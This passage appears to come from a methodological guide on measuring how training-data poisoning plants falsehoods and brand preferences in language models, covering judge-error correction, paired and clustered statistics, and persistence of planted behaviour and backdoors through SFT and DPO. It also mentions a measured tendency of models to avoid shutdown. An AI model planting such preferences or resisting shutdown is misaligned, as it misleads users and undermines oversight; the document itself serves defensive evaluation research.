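Before using a judge, the tester needs a sample of replies that people have labelled with the judge's rubric. At least two people should label part of the sample independently, because a judge cannot be expected to agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Subramonian and colleagues labelled 2,400 model outputs as correct pronoun, wrong pronoun or no pronoun, and the two annotators agreed on 96% of the 200 outputs they both labelled.

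The choice of judge can greatly affect the accuracy of the scores. Wang and colleagues compared ways of extracting the chosen option from written survey answers. Searching for matching text was right 55% of the time. Mistral 7B was right 35% of the time without examples, 72% with four examples, 96% after training on 80 labelled replies, and 99% after training on 1,000. Today's much stronger judges will probably need less preparation, but the tester can only know that by checking them on the replies being scored.

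Overall accuracy is a poor summary if the planted falsehood is rare. If 5% of replies contain it, a judge that labels every reply as free of it is still right 95% of the time. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately avoids this problem. Sensitivity is the share of replies containing the falsehood that the judge labels as containing it. Specificity is the share of the other replies that the judge labels as not containing it.

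### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

With these two measures, the tester can estimate the true rate from the judge's labels. The judge reports the falsehood in two situations. Either the reply contains it and the judge detects it, or the reply does not and the judge is mistaken. Therefore

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with the true rate gives

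observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judges. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and labels 12% of the treated model's replies and 6% of the clean model's as containing the falsehood:

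treated: (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85 = 8.2%

clean: (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.85 = 1.2%

According to the judge's labels, the treated model gives the falsehood twice as often as the clean model. After correction, the ratio is seven to one, because most of the judge's positive labels for the clean model were false alarms. The shift changes less, from 6 points to about 7.

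Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate variance for the corrected rate that includes this source of error:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ ] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n replies and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity s₀ is estimated from m₀ human-labelled replies without the falsehood, and the sensitivity s₁ from m₁ replies with it. The standard error is the square root of the variance and gives the typical size of the chance error. If the clean model wrote 1,000 replies and people labelled 100 of each kind, the standard error would be 2.7 percentage points, more than twice the estimate of 1.2%.

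Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, so the tester should spend most of the labels on replies without the falsehood. Under a rule from the same paper, the tester in this example would label about 11 times as many of these as of replies with the falsehood, which lowers the standard error to about 2.1 points with the same 200 labels. If people instead read 200 random replies from the clean model and counted the falsehoods, the standard error would be only 0.8 points. For a rare error in a single model, using a judge may therefore give a less precise estimate than having people read a modest number of replies. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, was accurate enough to give a lower variance than human labels alone, although one was on an easier set of comparisons.

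For the shift between two models, the judge looks more useful. If its error rates are the same for both, subtracting one corrected rate from the other gives

corrected shift = (treated observed rate − clean observed rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The uncertain false-alarm rate in the numerator cancels. In the example, with 1,000 replies per model, the standard error of the shift is about 1.5 points, whereas splitting 200 human readings between the two models would give a standard error of about 3 points. This gain depends entirely on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes on both models' replies.

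### When the judge errs differently on the two models

Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.95 on the clean model's replies but only 0.89 on the treated model's. The treated model's corrected rate is then (0.12 + 0.89 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.89 − 1), or 1.3%, compared with 1.2% for the clean model. The apparent shift falls from 7 points to about 0.1, although the judge's labels are the same as before.

Planted text can easily cause such a difference by making a model less definite. In the earlier example, the two sets of 200 replies had 40 and 80 non-committal answers. If the judge wrongly reports the falsehood in 1% of true replies and in 20% of non-committal ones, which are harder to classify, its specificity is 95% for the clean model and 90% for the treated model, because the treated model hedges more. If the tester uses 95% for both and a sensitivity of 0.90, the corrected rates are 5% and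 20%. The true rates are 5% and 15%, so the correction overstates the shift by half.

Lee and colleagues show that their formula still works if the labelled sample contains a different share of correct answers from the test data, but they assume that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when those rates change. He compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions, with two other models as judges. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw labels put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 with the other. Applying the correction with the same error rates for both models widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence intervals excluded the true difference by a wide margin.

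Both judges were much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. With the first judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies every error. This example shows how badly the correction can fail, but it should usually do better, because a judge that only has to decide which of two mountains a reply ranks higher should be far more accurate, and a treated model resembles its clean counterpart more closely than Gemma resembles Qwen.

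The remedy is to label a random sample of replies from each model and calculate sensitivity and specificity separately. This makes the estimates less precise, sometimes hopelessly so. In the biology example, separate corrections gave intervals about 100 percentage points wide. Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

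estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate in the sample)

The method sets λ to minimise the variance. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human rate, so the judge's errors do little harm. On the biology questions, the judge correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

A difference in J between the two models is a sign that a shared correction may mislead, but a shared correction can also mislead when there is no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the confidence intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the two models' true accuracies were almost identical. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, again with intervals that excluded the true difference. A planted preference may well be that large. The tester should therefore publish the raw labels,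 the corrected rates, and each model's sensitivity, specificity and number of human labels. If the shared and separate corrections lead to different conclusions, the tester needs more human labels before claiming a shift.

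## Calculating the shift and its uncertainty

Once every answer has a label, the shift is the treated model's preference rate minus the clean model's. An invented study has 50 entity pairs with 10 held-out prompts each, the layout that Zhang and colleagues used for products. The clean model favours the target on 240 of the 500 prompts (48%) and the treated model on 290 (58%), so the shift is 10 percentage points. It is harder to decide how far to trust that figure, because a shift can also come from an unlucky choice of questions or from chance differences between two training runs.

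### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Both models should answer the same prompts, and the tester should keep the two answers to each prompt together instead of recording only the totals.

| | Treated model favours the target | Treated model favours the alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model favours the target | 210 | 30 | 240 |
| Clean model favours the alternative | 80 | 180 | 260 |
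| Total | 290 | 210 | 500 |

The models agree on 390 prompts. On the other 110, the treated model switches towards the target 80 times and away from it 30 times, which gives the same shift as before:

shift = (80 − 30) / 500 = 10 points

For the standard error of this shift, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives one formula for analysts who ignore the matching between answers and another for those who use it. If the tester ignores it, the variances of the two rates add up:

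unpaired standard error = √[ p_C × (1 − p_C) / n + p_T × (1 − p_T) / n ]

= √[ 0.48 × 0.52 / 500 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 500 ] = 3.1 points

Here n is the number of prompts, and p_C and p_T are the clean and treated models' preference rates. For the paired version, each prompt gets a difference d, which is +1 if the treated model switches towards the target, −1 if it switches away and 0 if the models agree. The variance of d is the share of prompts that switch minus the square of the shift:

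paired standard error = √[ (0.22 − 0.10²) / 500 ] = 2.0 points

The paired figure is smaller because some prompts lead almost any model to favour one brand. If the 500 prompts happen to include many questions where HP has an obvious advantage, both models' rates rise and the difference between them hardly changes. A study that asked each model different questions would need about 1,170 prompts per model to be as precise.

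The shift plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. If the tester repeated the study many times with new prompts, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true shift. Here the interval runs from 6 to 14 points with pairing and from 4 to 16 without it. Pairing also works for graded scores. The tester subtracts the clean model's log-likelihood difference from the treated model's on each prompt, then divides the standard deviation of the results by √n to get the standard error.

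McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the switches. If the planted text had no effect, each switch would be equally likely to go either way. With b switches towards the target and c away from it,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (80 − 30) / √110 = 4.8

The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the result and an even split. A score at least this far from zero would arise by chance about twice in a million studies. That probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

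If there are few switches, the tester should calculate the p-value exactly, treating each switch as a coin toss. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a change of prompt raised the number of flawed items that Claude Fable 5.1 rejected from 15 of 20 to 18 of 20. Four answers switched to rejection and one switched away from it. Despite its size, this 15-point rise has a p-value of 0.38.

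Some answers switch even if nobody has changed the model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice with the same command on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of the scores changed. With different hardware or serving software, 2.4% to 2.8% changed. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic causes these changes. In the identical rerun, the switches nearly cancelled out, and accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. On 500 prompts, a tester should expect 7 to 14 such switches. The number of switches is therefore weak evidence of tampering, so McNemar's test measures the imbalance between switches in one direction and switches in the other.

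### Why 500 prompts are not 500 independent observations

The calculations so far count every prompt as separate evidence, even though ten prompts about HP and Epson all test one planted preference. The treated model will probably switch on several of them if the planted text worked for HP, but it may switch on none of the ten Fitbit prompts if the text failed for Fitbit. Fu and colleagues' results for Starbucks and Tesla showed that planted material can work this unevenly.

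The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the differences d resemble each other within an entity pair. It is zero if the true shift is the same for every pair, and 1 if all ten prompts about a pair always switch together. For m prompts per pair, the variance of the average shift grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.3 in the example, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error rises from 2.0 to 2.0 × √3.7, or about 3.9 points, and the 95% interval widens to roughly 2 to 18 points. The 500 prompts give about as much information as 135 independent ones. The shift still differs from zero, with a z-score of about 2.5 instead of 4.8, but the effect of the planted text could be anywhere from trivial to large.

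A tester can get the same standard error without estimating ρ by calculating the shift for each of the 50 entity pairs and dividing the standard deviation of those shifts by √50. In the example, the standard deviation is 27.9 points, which again gives a standard error of 3.9. This works if every pair has the same number of prompts. For unequal numbers, Miller provides a clustered formula that adds up the deviations within each pair before squaring them.

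The correction can be large on real tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, scored a small model on sets of 100 school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. Ten rewordings of the question about Mont Blanc and Mount Everest resemble ten variants of a template, so factual items may have a higher ρ than product questions about reliability, ink and price.

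The wider interval applies to conclusions about entity pairs in general. If the tester cares only about these 50 pairs, the differences between them are not a source of error, and the standard error in the example falls to 1.7 points. This smaller figure supports the claim that the treated model favours these targets more than the clean model does, but not a prediction for a brand outside the study.

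### Resampling whole entity pairs

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the existing one. To keep the clusters intact, the tester draws 50 entity pairs at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn pair includes all ten of its prompts and both models' answers. The tester repeats the draw 10,000 times, calculating the shift each time, and drops the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results to get a 95% interval. Drawing single prompts instead would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow.

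This method needs a good number of entity pairs, and three, as in Graf and colleagues' experiments, are too few. Suppose the three shifts are 2, 8 and 20 points. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three pairs with replacement, and one of them consists of the lowest pair three times. Since 1/27 is 3.7%, more than the 2.5% the tester cuts off, the interval always runs from the lowest shift to the highest, here from 2 to 20. It misses the median shift of the wider population whenever all three pairs happen to fall on the same side of it. The chance of avoiding that is

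1 − 2 × (½)³ = 75%

The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true value only 75% of the time. An interval based on the t distribution, which accounts for the small number of pairs, runs from −13 to 33 points. It reflects the uncertainty better but rules out little, and more prompts about the same three pairs would not narrow it much.

Qiu observed the same decline on real benchmarks. The bootstrap intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On coding tasks, the figure was 53% with two software repositories and zero with one, because there was nothing to resample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that the clustered formula also gives intervals that are too narrow when data are scarce. A Bayesian model with clusters did better, but it had an advantage because the simulated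 data followed its assumptions.

With few entity pairs, it can help to take ρ from a larger earlier study and widen the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. In Qiu's tests, this brought the coverage of single-attempt scores back to between 93% and 98%. The earlier study must resemble the new one, because a ρ from product questions may be far too low for factual ones.

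### Questions, repeated samples and training runs

Sampling written answers adds another source of variation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests. The standard deviation of scores between runs was 5 to 15 points, and it was largest on the tests with the fewest questions.

Averaging K answers to each prompt divides the variance from sampling by K. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that sampling usually contributed more noise than the choice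 of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, averaging reduced the smallest significant difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. These tests all had right and wrong answers, so the balance between the two sources of noise may differ for preferences.

If the model gives ten answers to each of 500 prompts, the tester should average the ten results for each prompt and then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages, grouped by entity pair. The 5,000 answers are not independent observations.

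The measured shift can depend on the training run, because two models trained with the same recipe and data still differ if they start from different random parameters or read the data in a different order. With only one clean and one treated model, the tester cannot tell how much of the difference between them another pair of runs would reproduce, even by adding prompts or samples.

Choosing targets at random partly protects the estimate from accidental drift. If a clean model drifts towards HP and away from Fitbit by accident, the drift is as likely to oppose a target as to favour it. It therefore adds variation between entity pairs, which the standard error of 3.9 points already includes. The standard error does not include effects that move all the pairs together, such as a run in which the planted text had an unusually strong effect. On factual questions, where the target is always false,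 a run that is slightly worse at comparisons raises every planted-error rate.

Suppose such common movements have a standard deviation of 3 points in each model. Then

total standard error = √( 3.9² + 3² + 3² ) = 5.8 points

and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 21, which includes zero. Asking 50,000 prompts about new entity pairs would shrink the 3.9 but leave the other two terms as they are. Four training runs of each model would reduce the total to about 4.5 points.

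The 3 points are invented, and published evidence suggests that the true figure varies widely. *PoisonForge* (2026) planted behaviours in instruction-tuned models and repeated the training with three different random selections of poisoned examples. Most settings were fairly stable, but in one setting with Gemma 2 9B the success rate averaged 63.7% with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. The ranking of the settings by effectiveness still held. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) kept the data fixed and changed only the starting values and the order of the examples. The spread was about twice the error bar usually reported.

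Preferences can be unstable even when a benchmark score is stable. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs of a speech recognition model had error rates within 0.04 points of each other on one test set and up to 8.57 points apart on another. Wang compared models that differed only in their random seed. More of the differences were significant than expected by chance on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and fewer were on HellaSwag. A seed can affect many answers together, so McNemar's test can give a very small p-value for two clean models as easily as for a clean model and a treated one.

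The most useful addition to a small study is a second clean run. If the two clean models differ by 6 points on the same prompts, a shift of 10 points is not strong evidence of an effect. With several runs of each kind, the tester can calculate one preference rate per run and compare the two groups of rates. Testing pairs of treated and clean models at different sizes is a partial substitute for repeated runs. If planted text had no effect, the chance that all five treated models in five such pairs would score above their clean counterparts would be 1 in 32.

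When retraining takes too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests measuring how much the score fluctuates over the last few saved versions of the model from a single run. These versions share their starting point and most of their training, so the fluctuation may well understate the difference between separate runs.

### When the falsehood never appears

Suppose the treated model answers 300 prompts and never gives the planted falsehood. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester had proved that the rate is zero. If the true rate is π and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no falsehood in n answers is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

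(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 prompts produces the planted error, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 1%. Medical researchers call this approximation, 3 divided by the sample size, the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a drug doesn't cause the effect. A chatbot with a planted-error rate of just under 1% could misinform almost 10,000 of every million people who ask. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 independent prompts with no errors found, and somewhat more if the judge misses some falsehoods.

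This bound also depends on the prompts being independent. If the 300 prompts cover 30 facts and the design effect is 3.7, they are equivalent to about 81 independent prompts, and the bound rises to 3.7%. If the model always answers all ten prompts about a fact the same way, they are equivalent to only 30, and the bound is about 10%. The tester cannot estimate ρ from answers that are all alike, so it has to come from other data or a cautious guess.

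If the treated model gives the falsehood on five prompts and the clean model gives it on none, the exact two-sided McNemar test has a p-value of 0.06. Significance at the usual 5% level requires at least six switches in the same direction.

### More prompts or more entity pairs

The design effect also helps a tester decide how to spend a budget. The table keeps ρ at 0.3 and the variance of d at 0.21, as in the example. The last column shows the smallest true shift that the study would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors according to Miller's formula. This calculation ignores differences between training runs.

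| Entity pairs | Prompts per pair | Total prompts | Standard error | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 8.1 points | 23 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.9 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 3.6 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.0 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.8 points | 8 points |

Increasing the number of prompts per pair from 10 to 100 reduces the standard error by less than a tenth. Spreading the original 500 prompts over 100 pairs reduces it by almost a quarter. To detect a shift of 5 points, the tester would need about 244 pairs with ten prompts each.

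Adding entity pairs has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Someone has to plant text about each new pair, and if the poison rate stays fixed, each pair gets a smaller share of the poisoned text, which may weaken the effect under study. Adding prompts per pair is better if ρ is close to zero, or if the tester wants to know about HP and Epson in particular. A pilot with a few dozen pairs gives a rough estimate of ρ before the main study.

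Some prompts also contribute more than others to detecting a shift. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. They recommend dropping such questions when the only aim is to detect a difference, because running them uses resources without adding switches. A tester who does this with preferences should not report the resulting shift as if it applied to all prompts. If 200 of the 500 prompts in the example never switch, removing them raises the shift from 10 points to 50/300, or about 17 points.

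### Reporting the largest of many shifts

Reporting only the entity pair with the largest shift can present chance as a strong effect. Each of the 50 pairs has only ten prompts, so its own shift is very noisy. Suppose the planted text did nothing and 22% of prompts switched at random, half in each direction. In about nine of ten such studies, at least one pair would still shift 30 points or more towards the target.

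Testing each pair separately requires a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.001 for 50 pairs. Holm's method, which *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* applies to 40 tests, uses the same threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. With ten prompts per pair, neither method can produce a significant result in a two-sided test, because even if all ten prompts switch towards the target, the exact p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. Conclusions about single pairs therefore need more prompts per pair than conclusions about the average.

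Kübler and colleagues offer a test for the largest of many differences. For entity pairs, the tester calculates a McNemar z-score for each pair and notes the highest. The tester then sets the direction of every switch by coin toss, finds the highest z-score again, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulations in which the highest score is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value accounts for the search through 50 pairs, but not for a training run that happened to drift towards one brand.

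The tester can avoid most of these problems by naming the main result in advance, usually the average over all pairs, and publishing the shift for every pair alongside it. If one pair stands out, it is worth retesting with fresh prompts and comparing with a second clean model. The new shift will probably be smaller, because the tester picked that pair for its extreme result.

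## Measuring before and after alignment training

A tester who examines only the finished chatbot cannot tell whether alignment training removed a planted behaviour or the model never learned it. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with another of their attacks, a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests. After SFT and DPO, the attacked models were no less safe than the clean ones, and the researchers at first concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor. They later withdrew this conclusion because the models had not reliably shown the behaviour even before safety training.

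### The procedure

The remedy is to give the clean and treated models identical alignment training and test both at every stage.

1. Save both models at the end of pre-training.
2. Test them on the held-out prompts, written as text that a base model can continue.
3. Give both the same SFT, with the same examples, order and settings.
4. Test them on the same held-out prompts, now in the chat format.
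5. Give both the same DPO. Each model's own SFT version serves as its frozen reference copy.
6. Test them again in the chat format.

This produces six preference rates and three shifts. Every test should also include the general error rate. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), DPO on 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning made a planted behaviour less frequent in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the behaviour still occurred more than half the time. The model's benchmark scores also fell, so part of the reduction may have come from general damage to the model.

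SFT and DPO need separate tests because they can have different effects. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes backdoors planted during SFT that stopped working after DPO on clean data. A tester who measured the model only after SFT would have reported a behaviour that the final model no longer showed.

DPO can also leave a preference unchanged. If the reference model already favours HP printers, that preference adds nothing to the loss, and DPO will change it only if the training pairs involve printers or if other changes happen to affect it.

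### What the chat format does to the measurement

Base models have usually had little training on chat templates, the markers that separate turns in a conversation. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) therefore gives base models a statement to complete and aligned models a direct question, in their own template where one exists. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used the same prompts for both kinds of model in its main analysis. Because this could put the aligned models at a disadvantage, the researchers retested 21 of them with questions in their own templates.

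*LLM DNA* (2025) argues instead for leaving out the template. Its method identifies related models by comparing their responses, and it was 1–3% more accurate without the template. The researchers consider this comparison fairer because all models then receive the same kind of input. That is reasonable for tracing a model's ancestry, but when shoppers ask a chatbot about printers, their questions always go through the template.

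The template can change the results even if the parameters stay the same. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying it lowered accuracy on mathematics questions for all six models tested. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) separated the effect of the template from that of training. Eight base models and their aligned versions, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, answered questions about themselves. A judge recorded how often they added disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and how often they claimed to have feelings or experiences.

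| Model and format | Disclaimers | Claims of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Aligned, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Aligned, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The disclaimer rate is 41 points higher in the last row than in the first, but 17 of those points appeared only with the template, so the full increase can't be attributed to training alone. The rate of claims of experience rises after training if the tester uses plain text but falls if the tester uses the template. These numbers measure disclaimers and claims of experience rather than product preferences, so they don't apply to printers, but the same design can be used to test preferences about printers.

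A planted preference may be tied to the format of the planted text. Suppose a treated base model shows a shift of 19 points in plain text, and after SFT it shows 12 points in plain text and 3 in the chat format. Of the apparent 16-point drop, 7 points were lost within plain text, and the other 9 depend on the format. The 3-point shift is the right figure for users of the chatbot, but the preference is still in the parameters, and someone who builds a product on the model without its chat template may encounter it.

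The prompt format can hide a model's planted preference. Subtracting the clean model's rate does not correct for this, because the clean model has no planted preference to hide. The tester should therefore use the proper format at each stage for the main result, and also test the aligned models in the base models' format.

### Hedging and drift

Alignment training often makes models more cautious, which can hide a preference. In the following invented example, each model writes 200 replies about HP and Epson at each stage.

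| Stage | Model | HP | Epson | Neither | HP, all replies | HP, committed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Clean | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40% | 50% |
| Before | Treated | 120 | 40 | 40 | 60% | 75% |
| After | Clean | 20 | 20 | 160 | 10% | 50% |
| After | Treated | 30 | 10 | 160 | 15% | 75% |

As a share of all replies, the shift falls from 20 points before alignment training to 5 after it. Among replies that take a side, it is 25 points both before and after. The treated model now recommends HP to fewer shoppers, which is an improvement for them, but it still favours HP just as strongly when it takes a side. The preference would probably show again in a forced choice between the two names or a comparison of two prepared answers.

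The shift can also shrink because the clean model moves:

change in shift = change in treated rate − change in clean rate

*Alignment Pretraining* measured models before and after alignment training. The researchers pre-trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, including a clean model and a treated model that also saw extra documents about AI systems that behave well, which were meant to improve its behaviour. They then measured how often each model chose the worse of two actions, such as avoiding shutdown. Before alignment training, the clean model did so 45% of the time and the treated model 9%. After alignment training with SFT and DPO, the rates were 34% and 9%. The gap narrowed from 36 points to 25 because the clean model improved. Some of that improvement came from a system prompt, added for the second test, that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

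Another of their models, trained on extra documents about AI systems that behave badly, chose the worse action 6 points more often than the clean model before alignment training and less often afterwards. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may have contributed to the reversal. Someone who tested only the final models might have concluded that the documents had improved the model's behaviour from the start.

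Churina and colleagues checked for drift using models that had extra training without the falsehoods. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* includes a similar control. It compares a baseline that had no additional pre-training with Llama 2 models trained further on state media and with a model trained further on general web text.

### A planted preference before and after SFT

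Graf and colleagues measured planted preferences before and after SFT, but did not apply DPO. The preferences were for Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 prompts with answers by hand, planted 40 and held out 20. A typical planted answer has three sentences and gives reasons for the preference, for example that flight crews praise Boeing's cockpits.

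They pre-trained models of five sizes at three poison rates, formatting the planted text as labelled user and assistant turns. The table shows the shift in points before and after SFT, averaged over the three entity pairs. The last column is calculated from the published shifts.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison rate | 0.01% | 0.1% | Retention at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
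| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

Retention is the share of the shift that remains after alignment training:

retention = shift after alignment / shift before alignment

For the largest model at the highest poison rate, the gap between the treated and clean models shrank from 19.0 percentage points before alignment training to 2.6 after, so about 14% of it remained. Drift in the clean model explains little of this loss, because its rate fell only from 52.5% to 51.3%, while the treated model's fell from 71.5% to 54.0%.

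The change of format may explain more. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same layout as its planted text, which is the most favourable condition for finding the preference, but tested the models after SFT in their chat template. They did not test the models after SFT in the planted layout, so the 14% combines the effect of SFT with that of the new format.

### Why retention is unstable

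Retention divides one uncertain number by another. If the errors in the two shifts are independent, its standard error is approximately

SE(retention) ≈ √( SE_after² + retention² × SE_before² ) / shift before

The published table has no error bars. If each shift has a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval for retention at the highest poison rate runs from 17% to 62% for the smallest model, from −15% to 23% at 709 million parameters and from −7% to 35% at 1.3 billion. The data then can't distinguish 4% from 14%, and even the difference between 40% and 14% could be chance. A standard error of 2 points is also optimistic, because there are only three entity pairs and results for prompts about the same pair tend to be similar.

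The retention ratio is unreliable when the shift before alignment is close to zero. At the lowest poison rate, the 65-million-parameter model has a shift of 3.0 points before SFT and 1.8 points after, so its retention is 60%. If the shift before SFT had been 1 point, retention would have been 180%. A tester should always publish both shifts, and include the ratio only if the first shift is clearly different from zero.

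Retention can also mislead when shifts are large enough to measure well. For the largest model, the shift after SFT is about 2 or 3 points at all three poison rates. Retention still falls from 21% at the lowest rate to 18% at the middle rate and 14% at the highest, because higher rates cause a larger shift before SFT. Retention alone would wrongly suggest that the effect of poisoning persists better at lower rates.

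### Reading the table closely

The shift after SFT is smaller at the highest poison rate than at the middle one, even though more planted text should normally increase the shift, or at least not reduce it. At 709 million parameters, the shift is 0.9 points at the highest rate and 2.7 at the middle one. At 1.3 billion, it is 2.6 and 3.3. Very heavy repetition might conceivably tie the preference more closely to the planted layout, but chance is the simpler explanation, since the differences are less than 2 points.

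The shifts at each size also share any error in the clean rate, because Graf and colleagues subtract the same clean rate from all of them. The 51.3% for the largest clean model after SFT is the lowest clean rate in their results. If it were 2 points too low by chance, the shifts left after SFT at that size would be only 0.3, 1.3 and 0.6 points. A second clean model would show whether any of the planted preference remained.

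The decline with model size has better support than any single ratio. Graf and colleagues repeated the experiment at the highest poison rate, once with the planted text formatted as questions and answers labeled Q and A, and once without labels. From the smallest model to the largest, the shift after SFT fell from 8.1 to 2.2 points with the labels and from 9.0 to −0.3 without them. Each repeat used different treated models but apparently the same clean ones. Whether the decline continues in models hundreds of times larger is unknown.

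It is also unclear exactly what the scores measure. With 20 held-out prompts for each of three entity pairs, scoring each prompt yes or no can only give multiples of 1/60, such as 55.0% or 56.7%. The smallest clean model scored 55.3%, which would be 33.2 prompts out of 60. Counting each prompt twice, once for each order of the names, would not produce 55.3% either.

The most likely explanation is that Graf and colleagues averaged probabilities. One caption describes the scores as how often the model prefers the promoted entity, but another refers to a "poison preference probability". Averaging over repeated runs could also give finer fractions. The appendices contain no scoring formula, so anyone reproducing the numbers would need to look for it in the evaluation code.

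The distinction affects the main result. Suppose the log-likelihood difference is +0.92 on every held-out prompt before SFT and +0.16 afterwards. The average probability of the target answer falls from 71.5% to 54%, as it did in the largest treated model, but a yes/no score would be 100% both times. Real prompts will vary, but SFT or the new format could have weakened the model's preferences without reversing many of them. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) reports a related result for Qwen2.5 models. Switching to the chat template greatly increased the average margin between two responses in two of the aligned models, yet the aligned models still agreed with a reference ranking more often than their base versions did. Publishing the yes/no score next to the average probability would show whether the planted preferences mostly weakened or reversed.

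### Comparison with the 2024 study

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that planted preferences persist through SFT and DPO, while Graf and colleagues found that SFT alone removed most of the shift, especially in larger models. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after alignment training, compared with a clean model. A preference that lost nine tenths of its strength could still meet this definition.

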